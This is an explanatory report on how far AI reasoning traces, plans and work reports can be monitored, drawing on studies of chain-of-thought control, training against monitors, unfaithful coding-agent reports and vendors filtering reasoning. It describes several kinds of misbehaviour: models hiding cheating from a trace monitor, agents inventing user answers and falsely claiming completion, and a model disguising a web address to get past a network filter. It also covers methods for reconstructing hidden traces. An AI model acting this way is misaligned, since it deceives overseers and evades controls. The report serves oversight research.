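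The results for one set of health questions are more worrying. A patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the trace looked independent of it. Astra's traces revealed less about this influence than Sol's, even when they were longer. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the answers would have learned more about the influence from Astra, the newer model.

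### Controlling what the trace contains

The first large study of controllability, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026), had reassuring results. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each of which paired a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. A model's score was the share of its traces that complied.

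The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, and no frontier model scored above 15.4%. The lowest score was 0.1%. The models had usually understood the instruction, and many wrote in the trace that they were failing to follow it but kept failing. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, the training stage that strengthens whatever helps a model score well on tasks. The control score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during this stage.

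Six months later, Astra did not follow that pattern. Its control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why when it published the system card. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. Sol and an older model, given the same instruction, failed to keep the question out of their traces.

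A model's ability to control its written reasoning and its ability to answer without it probably reinforce each other. In the March study, models had slightly more control on easy tasks. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* suggests that this is because a model can solve such tasks without written reasoning, which makes the text easier to manipulate. OpenAI likewise found that Astra's control increased along with its ability to answer without written reasoning.

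These tests are limited as evidence about deception because they show only whether a model can shape its trace when told to. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models that pursue bad aims of their own accord. But obedience is also a concern when a company displays traces, because the company that runs the agent writes its instructions. An insurer could instruct its agent never to mention cost targets in its reasoning. With the models of early 2026, the targets would probably have appeared in the trace anyway. A model with Astra's control might well leave them out and still take them into account, and neither the handler nor the traveller could tell from the trace.

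### The dispute over recurrent depth

Part of the argument about Astra concerns its architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside the model. A language model produces each fragment of text by passing numbers through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. The number of layers is the model's depth. Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that depth limits how many steps of calculation the model can do in a row before it has to write something down.

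A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before writing the next fragment of text. For example, a hypothetical 100-layer model that runs 50 of its layers twice has an effective depth of 150 layers, but the extra calculation produces no text.

Whether this matters depends on the amount of looping. If a model has depth *L* and writes *T* fragments before its answer, the longest possible chain of calculations in which each depends on the last is roughly *L* × (*T* + 1). With a depth of 100 and a trace of 1,000 fragments, that is about 100,000 calculations. Doubling the depth and removing the trace gives only 200, so a model with modest looping still depends on written text for long chains of reasoning. But a developer who ran the whole stack 1,000 times per fragment would get a chain of about 100,000 calculations without any text.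 Researchers call this "neuralese", meaning reasoning in numbers that people cannot read.

Two days before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. OpenAI disclosed little, and the system card's discussion of monitorability mentions only "architectural changes". Within hours of the report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its flagship model of 2023. He wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also said that reading traces was a fragile method on a downward trend, for reasons unrelated to architecture. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, which had asked developers to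 report on monitorability.

The critics worried mainly about what comes after Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". But he recognised that the looping in Astra seemed limited and that the model still relied on written reasoning to some extent. According to the statements collected in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he feared that OpenAI would increase the looping until almost all of the reasoning happened out of sight. Buck Shlegeris similarly said that OpenAI could now do this on a massive scale. Alex Mallen added that outsiders would find it harder to know whether the company was being safe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the news "very bad if true" but, after Pachocki's reply, decided that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed.

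Others doubt that looping has much to do with Astra's less informative traces. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 paper, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical explainers on language models, argues similarly in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and goes back over its work less often, so it needs less written reasoning. He notes that Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, used 80% more text than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol was harder to interpret.

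The evidence fits a position between the two camps. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's increased control over its trace, but the November study found that some architectural changes improve a separate property, reasoning without written steps. Pachocki's figure limits how deep Astra can be, but it does not show how much the added depth contributed to the rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, and it does not apply to the next model. OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit", but it has not defined that limit, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

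If Korbak and Raschka are right, the outlook for reasoning traces is arguably worse, because OpenAI could undo a harmful architectural choice, but it and its competitors could hardly stop making their models more capable.

### Rewarding a trace for how it looks

Training can also change a trace directly, if the developer scores the trace as well as the answer. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated during training. A monitor that read the model's trace caught more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. The researchers then used the monitor in training, penalising the model whenever its trace contained a bad thought, such as a plan to cheat. The model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it in the trace.

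This probably happens because a model can avoid a penalty on its trace either by not cheating or by not writing about cheating, and only the second lets it keep the reward from cheating. The model then continues to cheat, and the developer loses the best evidence of it.

OpenAI has since committed to not putting direct pressure of this kind on the traces of its frontier models, but it later found that it had accidentally graded some traces during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that the effect on monitorability was unlikely to be substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake,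 which may be why Claude models used to have more control over their traces than OpenAI's models did.

Training pressure can also affect the trace indirectly. Pachocki says that current models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between the text they train and the text they mean to leave alone. For example, an AI insurance agent might draft a polite letter to the traveller halfway through its reasoning. Training that improves the letter could also change how the model writes the reasoning before and after it, even if the company never scores a trace.

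Training does not always make traces worse. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes an extra training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, *I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*), where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y* and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty left after reading the trace *C*. Suppose an agent is equally likely to recommend payment or refusal, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the trace makes a reader 90% sure of the recommendation, about 0.47 bits remain, so the trace supplied about 0.53 bits.

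This method needs no monitor and no list of bad thoughts, so the model isn't trained against any particular detector. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one because its trace had been compressed and another because it had been trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The objective still has a gap, because a reader can learn a great deal about the recommendation from a confident argument for payment even if the trace leaves out the remark in the traveller's letter that prompted it.

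Showing traces to customers gives a company commercial reasons to make them tidy, courteous and free of embarrassing remarks. Suppose the travel insurer's agent writes, "The claimant's English is poor, so the receipt may be forged." A traveller who read that would rightly complain. The developer might respond by training the model not to write such sentences, or by training it on customers' ratings of the reasoning, which would have much the same effect. Baker's result suggests that the sentence could disappear while the suspicion still influenced decisions. The insurer would then receive fewer complaints, but its engineers would no longer see the prejudice they needed to fix.

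A developer can reduce this risk by leaving the trace untrained and writing a separate account for customers, which it can polish without altering the trace. The trace is useful as evidence only if someone has access to it and reads it. Customers, however, see a different document from the one the model worked with.

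## How far an agent's plans and reports match what it did

Besides its reasoning trace, an agent usually writes a plan before it acts and a report when it stops. Both describe actions, so a reader can check them against the action log. The trace is harder to check because researchers can test it only by experiment.

The plan may be a sentence or two of ordinary text, or a list of tasks that the model enters through a special tool. Either way, it becomes part of the transcript and can influence later steps, but the software runs whichever tool the model requests next, whether or not the plan mentioned it. Departing from a plan is often sensible. If the insurance agent plans to apply clause 7 and then finds that the insurer has replaced the policy, it should change its plan.

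The model writes the report, its final response, from the same transcript, where planned steps that never happened appear as text alongside steps that did. The company that runs the agent also shapes the report. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, developers control the length and tone of the model's replies through their instructions.

### Plans, logs and reports from 5,851 coding sessions

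Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared all three records using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The collection includes 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 83% of the sessions.

Prose and tool calls are hard to compare directly, so the researchers reduced each record to a sequence of actions, each classed as one of six types, such as reading, writing or running commands. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the planned steps and the claims in the final report. Simple rules then matched claims to logged actions, and the model decided the cases the rules could not.

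Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. For a plan *P* and a log *L*, it is 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*)/|*P*|, where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, and |*P*| is the number of steps in the plan. Suppose the insurance agent plans to find the clause, read the receipt, fetch the airline record and ask the airline about refunds, but does only the first three. The divergence is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25.

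The researchers also define a measure called repair, which compares the report *R* with the plan *P* and the log *L*. It is LCS(*R*, *P*)/|*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*)/|*R*|, so it is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. If the insurance agent reported all four planned steps, repair would be 4/4 − 3/4, or 0.25, because the report would include an enquiry the agent never made.

| Measure | What it captures | Mean |
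|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to | 0.906 |
| Recoverability | How well a model could rebuild the log from the report alone, where 1 is perfect | 0.202 |
| Divergence | Share of planned steps missing from the log or out of order | 0.357 |
| Repair | Resemblance of the report to the plan, minus its resemblance to the log | 0.105 (median 0) |

The omission figure means that reports referred to about one action in eleven, but both this figure and the recoverability score mainly reflect how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even a perfectly accurate report of that length would therefore have an omission score of 0.93. Recoverability is similarly limited, since a reader who correctly inferred six of the 59 actions, and nothing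 false, would score only 0.18. For the hotel claim, which involved three tool calls, a short report could easily cover everything.

A developer could not have told from a short report that the agent's work needed correcting. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, but developers were also no more likely to change the code later when an agent diverged further from its plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connect this to Lucy Suchman's 1987 argument that people use plans as a resource while they act, and that the appearance of having followed a plan is largely reconstructed afterwards.

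The agents' reports showed some evidence of such reconstruction. Overall, the reports did not favour the plan, and repair was positive in only 38.7% of sessions. But repair rose as agents diverged further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The reports were closer to the log when agents kept to their plans, whereas the typical report looked more like the abandoned plan than the work when agents departed furthest from it.

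Part of the relationship between divergence and repair is arithmetic. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, the report cannot share anything with the plan that it doesn't also share with the log, so repair cannot be positive. The maximum possible repair rises with divergence. But the formula doesn't force a report to resemble the plan more than the log when the two differ, and in the most divergent sessions reports usually did. The researchers cannot say why, and they do not infer any intention to mislead. The model may have learned to tell coherent stories, or it may use the plan as an outline when it summarises.

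The six action types are also crude. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. The method classed those searches as running commands, the same type as running tests, so it could have counted a planned test run as done.

The researchers checked both parts of the analysis that relied on a language model. About 81% of the planned steps the model extracted were in the text, which met the standard they had set. The model did much worse at judging whether the log supported a claim. In a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 66, while a human coder accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how many claims were false. An insurer that uses one model to approve another's reports could also find that it accepts claims a human would reject.

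The claims that the human coder rejected were mostly about outcomes. One agent reported creating a pull request (a formal proposal to add changes to a project), but its log contained no command that would create one. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ended with a status check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that developers should see the report alongside the plan and the log, and that they need the log most when the agent has departed from its plan. They suggest linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it and marking claims that have no such action. They would use the plan to show where the work changed direction, not as a checklist.

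### Reports of work that agents had not done

A second study of the same collection, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), did estimate how often reports are wrong. It compared 435 reports with the records that preceded them. One researcher labelled each report and another verified the labels. The study found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. This figure is not an estimate for all coding agents, because developers chose to share these sessions and some claims were impossible to settle.

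Researchers examined 339 inaccurate claims by coding agents, all from conversations in which the user objected and the agent then conceded. They started from problems catalogued in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions. About 69% of the claims overstated what the agent had achieved. The rest misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong place or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

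Many of these reports followed real work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. In another, an agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the old version. A log that listed only successful commands would have seemed to confirm both reports, because the errors were in where the first agent uploaded its work and which version the second agent checked.

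When a user objected to a false claim, the case took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded agent activity.

Serious cases are much rarer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, using a language model as judge and a second model to challenge its most severe verdicts. A false claim counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim about the work.

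In one of the severe cases, an agent was supposed to interview a developer about a product and record the decisions. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an empty answer. After each one, the agent wrote that the developer had chosen a particular option. It then saved these invented choices in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The developer asked why no questions had appeared and where the answers had come from. The log would have contained sixteen calls to the question tool, so someone who checked only that the calls were made, and not what they returned, would have missed the problem.

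Developers test whether models invent results before releasing them. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic gave its models 500 requests to run code, read a file or query a database when no tool for doing so was available. The honest response is to say that the tool is missing. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases, compared with 95% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the test deliberately hard by choosing requests that had led a still earlier model to invent results.

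Anthropic also showed models the records of coding tasks with obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass, and asked for a summary of the work. It chose records in which the original model had misled the user. Most earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 left them out far less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reported that the model was less likely than previous ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

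Agents' false reports tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the recorded actions and the delivered files. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In another 21 reports, the agent acknowledged that it had failed or finished only part of the work, and the records contradicted none of these. The numbers are small, but they suggest that readers can mostly trust admissions of failure and reserve their checks for claims of success. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) likewise found that agents facing obstacles sometimes concealed failures or claimed operations they had never performed. It compared these agents to employees who hide bad news from a manager.

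### What the action log can settle

The action log is better evidence of what an agent did than the model's own account, because the surrounding software writes the log. The model cannot add or remove a call by what it writes in its report. If it wrongly believes that the tests passed, that belief can affect everything it writes afterwards, but the log will still list only the test runs that happened.

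This holds only if the agent cannot edit the log and the log includes what each tool returned. Raza and colleagues propose that each result have a standard record containing a summary of the plan, the tools' inputs and outputs, and "evidence hashes". A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

In the hotel claim, suppose the agent's report contains the sentence "I checked the airline record." The handler can compare it with the log.

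| What the log contains | What the handler can conclude |
|---|---|
| No call to the airline's system | The agent did not check the record while working on this claim |
| A call that returned an error or nothing | The agent tried, but learned nothing about the flight |
| A call that returned the record for the wrong date | The agent checked a record, but not the relevant one |
| A call that returned the 18:40 cancellation and the 09:15 seat | The sentence is true, and the handler can recalculate the delay |

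In the first three cases the recommendation might still be right, since the flight may well have been cancelled. But the handler should look up the flight before approving payment.

Even a complete log can fail to show whether an action had the intended result. *AgentSWE* cautions that an entry marked as completed does not show that the files ended up in the intended state. Similarly, the log may record that the bank's system accepted the insurance agent's payment instruction, even if the traveller never receives the money.

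An agent's motives are even harder to establish than its actions. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 needed figures from a website but had been told not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote in its trace that it would see whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the web address into fragments, which disguised the address from the filter. A log of that command is good evidence of what the model did, and better evidence than the trace, but it doesn't establish why the model did it. Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions. These referred to a trick for getting past the filter, but the company warns that such descriptions can include made-up details.

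For the hotel claim, the log likewise cannot show whether the agent assumed that the airline had paid no refund or never considered the question. It also doesn't show which options the agent rejected. If the policy search returned clause 7 and another clause that covers delays, the log would list both. Any reason the agent gave for choosing clause 7 would be in the reasoning trace, which the handler may not be able to see.

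## How AI companies filter reasoning before customers see it

If the travel insurer rents its model over the internet, the model writes its reasoning trace on the AI company's computers, and the company decides what to send back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google send a summary of the trace or no reasoning at all. The insurer controls only how much of what it receives about the €140 recommendation appears on the claims handler's screen.

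### From the model to the handler's screen

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a chapter of the company's developer manual, describes the first filter. Suppose the insurance agent runs on a Claude model, which has just written two pages about the policy, including the false start over which clause applies. A second model summarizes those pages. The first model never receives the summary, so it can't affect the recommendation. Anthropic then sends the insurer's software the summary, an encrypted copy of the full trace, and the agent's next request, to fetch the airline record.

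The insurer's software fetches the record and sends it back with the encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software must not alter. Anthropic's server decrypts the copy, so the model continues from its original reasoning rather than the summary.

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) why AI companies send customers reasoning they cannot read. In some modes, the company does not store the conversation between requests, so the customer's software has to send the whole transcript with each new request, including the earlier reasoning the model needs to continue the task. The insurer can therefore have a complete copy of the agent's reasoning in its own files without being able to read any of it.

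A setting called "display" controls whether the insurer receives a summary of the reasoning ("summarized") or an empty field in its place ("omitted"). Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return summaries by default, while most newer ones omit them, so an insurer that upgrades its model without changing the setting may stop receiving them. No setting returns the raw trace. The insurer also can't reliably get it by telling the agent to include its reasoning in the answer, because several recent models may refuse such a request as "reasoning extraction".

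The third value, "updates", is still in testing. It hides the reasoning but returns short progress notes that some models write between tool calls. In the insurance claim, a note might read "Clause 7 covers the hotel. Checking the length of the delay." The model writes these notes for the person watching, so they are closer to a report than to a trace. Anthropic condenses them too before sending them. The model can skip any note, and it writes fewer in long chains of tool calls, where someone watching would probably want them most. With "summarized", progress notes and summaries of reasoning arrive in the same form, so the insurer cannot tell them apart.

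### What other companies send

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it kept the raw reasoning traces private. A few months later, DeepSeek released R1 and let customers read the whole trace. In the manual for its reasoning model at the time, DeepSeek invited them to "view, display, and distill" the reasoning, so they could also train other models on it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now return encrypted reasoning instead of readable traces.

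Current manuals show the same division. OpenAI does not reveal the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra or its other hosted models, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes only an optional summary. But DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese companies known for open-weight models, return the reasoning as ordinary text in a separate field, according to their manuals *Thinking Mode* and *use thinking models*. Mistral, a French developer, also includes a full section of reasoning when a customer sets certain models to high effort.

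| Company | Reasoning the customer gets by default | What the customer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None on most newer models | A summary or progress notes |
| OpenAI | None | A summary, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation |
| Google | None | A summary |
| DeepSeek | The trace as readable text | No reasoning, by switching it off |
| Moonshot AI | The trace as readable text, though for its flagship model the company writes only that it "may be returned" | More or less reasoning effort |

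OpenAI cannot hide the reasoning traces of its open-weight models, the gpt-oss family, because whoever runs an open model can read everything it writes. These models label each message with a channel. Reasoning goes into the analysis channel, tool calls can go into the commentary channel, and the answer goes into the final channel. In the insurance claim, the deliberation over clause 7 would be in analysis, the request for the airline record in commentary, and the recommendation to pay €140 in final. The insurer's software can then show the handler only the final channel. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) asks developers not to show raw traces to end users and recommends a summary from a second model that also blocks harmful content.

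The channels affect what the model can consult later. Once it has given a final answer, the software should drop the analysis messages from the transcript before the next turn. If the handler then asks why the agent chose clause 7, the model must work out a reason from what remains, even if its reply reads like a memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's recent models keep earlier reasoning available by default, so their replies can draw on it, but the handler still can't compare the reply with the original reasoning.

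### Copying a model through its traces

Companies have a commercial reason to withhold traces, because rivals can use them for distillation, which means training a "student" model on the output of a stronger one. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) cites earlier work in which students learned far more from a stronger model's reasoning steps than from its answers alone. The paper also notes that in February 2026 Anthropic accused several competitors of large-scale campaigns to collect training data from its reasoning models. OpenAI discards earlier reasoning when a customer switches to a different family of models or to a weaker model, and it describes this as a safeguard against distillation.

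Encryption has not always kept the traces secret. Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models using only ordinary customer access. They could not compare the recovered text with the originals, but on most of 120 programming problems its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported. The researchers told the companies before publishing. Anthropic now ties the encrypted reasoning of four recent models to the account that produced it or a linked one, and OpenAI removes reasoning that comes from another organisation. *RECAST* (2026) reports that the earlier methods no longer work on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

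Zhang and colleagues generated full reasoning traces from summaries, without needing a leak. They started with an open model whose traces anyone can read, and had another model shorten each trace into a summary like the ones OpenAI sends. They then trained an "inversion model" to produce a full trace from a question, an answer and a summary. Finally, they gave it the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and trained student models on the traces it generated.

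A small Llama model scored 16.4% on a set of competition maths problems when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, and 52.4% when trained on the invented traces instead. The open model that supplied the examples did not account for all of the improvement. In another test, a student model scored 31.6% on science and maths questions after training on invented traces, and 19.7% after training on that open model's own traces.

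The researchers also tried the method on DeepSeek R1, whose real traces are available for comparison. They measured the overlap in words with a score called F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the invented trace that also appears in the real one and *R* is the share of the real trace that the invented one recovers. The score was about 53 out of 100 with summaries and 49 without them. If that small difference holds for other models, a company that hides its traces gains little extra protection by also withholding summaries. But the scores overstate how well the method works, because two accounts of the same problem share many words anyway. A model with no special training, asked to write a plausible trace, scored between 35 and 38.

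These results show that hiding traces does not prevent copying, but they don't establish how much hiding them slows a serious competitor. The student models were small, and nobody outside OpenAI can train one on GPT-5.4 mini's real traces to see how much better it would do. The method also needs readable traces to learn from, so it relies on companies such as DeepSeek continuing to publish them.

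However, copyists need the true trace less than customers do. Zhang and colleagues wanted text that would train a student model well, whether or not it matched what GPT-5.4 mini had written, and *RECAST* treats its reconstructions as substitutes for the hidden reasoning. A plausible invention doesn't help a handler who wants to know why the agent chose clause 7. Withholding the trace may therefore hurt honest customers more than determined copyists.

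### Harmful text, personal data and delay

Companies cite safety as well as commercial protection. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says the company shows reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". In its advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI says a raw trace may contain harmful content or repeat instructions that the developer did not mean users to see.

Panfilov and colleagues found evidence for the concern about harmful content. Models that safely refused a request in their visible answers had hazardous information in their hidden reasoning. Showing such a trace to the public would defeat the refusal. This justifies filtering traces before end users see them, but it is a weaker argument for keeping them from the engineers who build the agent. OpenAI lets developers read gpt-oss traces and trusts them to do the filtering. It had little choice with an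 open model, and the traces of a more capable model could be more dangerous, but the arrangement shows that a company can treat developers and end users differently.

Filtering out developers' instructions mainly protects the company that runs the agent. If the insurer had told its agent to keep payments under a monthly target, a raw trace might reveal this to the traveller. The insurer would consider that a leak, even though it might matter more to the traveller than anything else in the trace.

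Privacy is a stronger reason, because an agent that works with documents tends to repeat what is in them. A hotel receipt may show a home address or part of a card number, and a medical claim contains much more. *Leaky Thoughts*, a 2025 study, drew attention to private information that leaks into reasoning. Software developers often publish records of their sessions with coding agents, including the encrypted reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues later decoded 315,320 blocks of this reasoning and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. At that rate, about one piece of personal information per 860 blocks, a company that produces thousands of blocks a day could expect some to appear daily.

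The people who published these records could not have known what was in them. Some had removed sensitive details from the readable text but could not do the same for the encrypted text. In other cases, the personal details came from the model's stored memory rather than the user's request. Until the companies fixed the flaw, a capable stranger could read encrypted data that its owners could not. This is a reason for the insurer to avoid sending raw traces to more people than necessary, and to avoid storing encrypted ones for years as if they were harmless. An insurer that cannot read a trace cannot check it for a traveller's medical history or delete only that part.

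Even the amount of hidden reasoning can reveal confidential information. Green put a secret number in a model's instructions, told the model never to reveal it, and worked it out from how long the model reasoned about certain questions. Companies report the amount of reasoning so that customers can check their bills, but even this limited transparency about cost conflicts with secrecy.

Reducing delay is the weakest of the reasons for filtering reasoning. Anthropic recommends the "omitted" setting for products that do not display reasoning, because the answer starts to arrive sooner when the server does not send the reasoning first. But the model spends the same time reasoning either way, and Anthropic describes the delay added by its summaries as minimal. Reducing delay is a sensible reason to leave reasoning out by default, but it does not explain why a customer willing to wait cannot have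 the full trace.

Companies that withhold traces also have one less reason to train their models to make the traces look acceptable, which can hide bad behaviour without stopping it. But a company could still show traces to an auditor whose opinions are never used in training, and OpenAI accidentally graded some of its traces even though they were hidden.

### What customers cannot check

Customers pay for the reasoning whether or not they can read it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge for the tokens in the full trace, not the summary. Suppose the insurance agent writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token recommendation. With the "omitted" setting, the insurer pays for 6,300 tokens and can read 300 of them. Reasoning can be a large share of the tokens charged even for easy questions. Google's manual includes a sample response to a puzzle about which of three people lives in which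 house, and 297 of the 468 tokens charged for that response were reasoning. OpenAI warns that a model can use up its whole token allowance while reasoning, in which case the customer pays and receives no visible answer.

The companies report how many tokens were used for reasoning (Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the field it uses), but customers have to take the number on trust. The best outside evidence that the counts are right comes from Panfilov and colleagues. They assumed the counts were accurate and used them to judge whether they had recovered whole traces, but the close match also suggests that the companies were not inflating the counts. Outsiders will find this check harder to repeat now that the companies have closed at least some of the gaps. Even a correct count would not show whether the reasoning was worth buying. An engineer who could read the trace might notice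 that the agent uses half its tokens rereading clause 7, and rewrite its instructions.

Sometimes the summary is missing. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that an older model, o3, did not return the summaries they had requested. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff acknowledged the behaviour and linked it particularly to requests involving tools. OpenAI had improved the process for GPT-5 models by then. Still, a fault like this affects agents most, because they use tools on almost every task.

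The trace may leave out something that influenced the answer, and the summary, when it does arrive, may leave out something that was in the trace. Suppose that traces mention an influential remark 70% of the time, roughly the overall rate that Young found for planted hints, and that summaries keep 80% of those mentions. The handler would then learn about the remark only 56% of the time. The 80% figure is invented, because there appears to be no published measurement of how accurately the companies' summaries reflect the traces. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" but gives no error rate, and OpenAI's and Google's manuals don't give one either.

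The available evidence is about length and detail. Panfilov and colleagues found that the reasoning they recovered was more detailed than the official summaries, as one would expect of a summary. Zhang and colleagues calculated that GPT-5.4 mini's traces were typically about 4.2 times as long as its summaries. At that ratio, the agent's 6,000 tokens would shrink to about 1,400. The summary might omit only repetition, or it might omit the agent's false start over which clause applies, which would show the handler where to look.

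One summary that Zhang and colleagues reproduce shows how hard it can be to find the source of an error. The problem is to find the number *k* that makes *ka* + *b* parallel to *a* − 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are vectors. According to the summary, the first step is to "compute k as a + b", which makes no sense because *k* is a number and *a* + *b* is a vector. The final answer uses the right expression and correctly gives *k* as −1/3. The first model may have made a mistake in its trace and recovered, or the second model may have garbled a correct step when summarizing it. OpenAI could find out by comparing the trace with the summary, but the customer has only the summary.

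Researchers could measure this kind of distortion with open-weight models, where they can compare the trace with its summary. They could plant hints in questions, select the traces that acknowledge the hints, and count how many of their summaries, written by a second model, keep the acknowledgement. The result would apply only to that second model, not to the summarisers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use. For a closed model, the insurer can rerun old claims with a planted remark, as it would to test the traces. Where the remark changes the recommendation, the insurer can count how many summaries mention it. If a summary doesn't, the insurer won't know whether the trace also left the remark out, but it will know how often its handlers would have had no warning.

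## How seeing the reasoning affects people's judgement of an answer

Even a summary that includes everything important in the insurance agent's reasoning is useful only if it leads the claims handler to accept more of the agent's right recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones.

Researchers test ways of showing an AI's reasoning by asking people to judge its answers with or without some account of that reasoning. Judging individual answers is simpler than supervising an agent through a long task, but a claims handler does much the same thing when deciding whether to approve an AI's recommendation.

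### Two measures of misplaced trust

False trust is the share of the answers a reader judged correct that were wrong. It is easily confused with the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. Suppose the insurance agent assesses 100 claims and gets 80 right. One handler accepts 72 of the right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. That handler's false trust is 10%, because 8 of the 80 accepted recommendations were wrong, but the handler accepted 40% of the wrong recommendations. A more suspicious colleague accepts 36 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones. The colleague's false trust is also 10%, but the colleague accepted only 20% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 44 right ones.

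In general, let *r* be the share of the agent's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers the reader accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers the reader accepts, which measures overreliance. Then:

false trust = (1 − *r*)*b* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

False trust therefore falls when the agent improves, even if the reader is no more careful. A reader who accepts 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones has a false trust of about 42% if half the agent's answers are right, and under 4% if 95% are. In both cases, the reader accepts more than half of the wrong answers. An insurer that tracked only false trust could easily mistake an improvement in the agent for more careful checking.

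Both measures are based on how each answer turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this can be unfair to the reader. They imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so a lender who followed the advice both times is counted as relying on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite having no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people defer to the AI when they should expect it to do better than they would. Most of the experiments on reasoning traces avoid the problem by using questions with a known answer.

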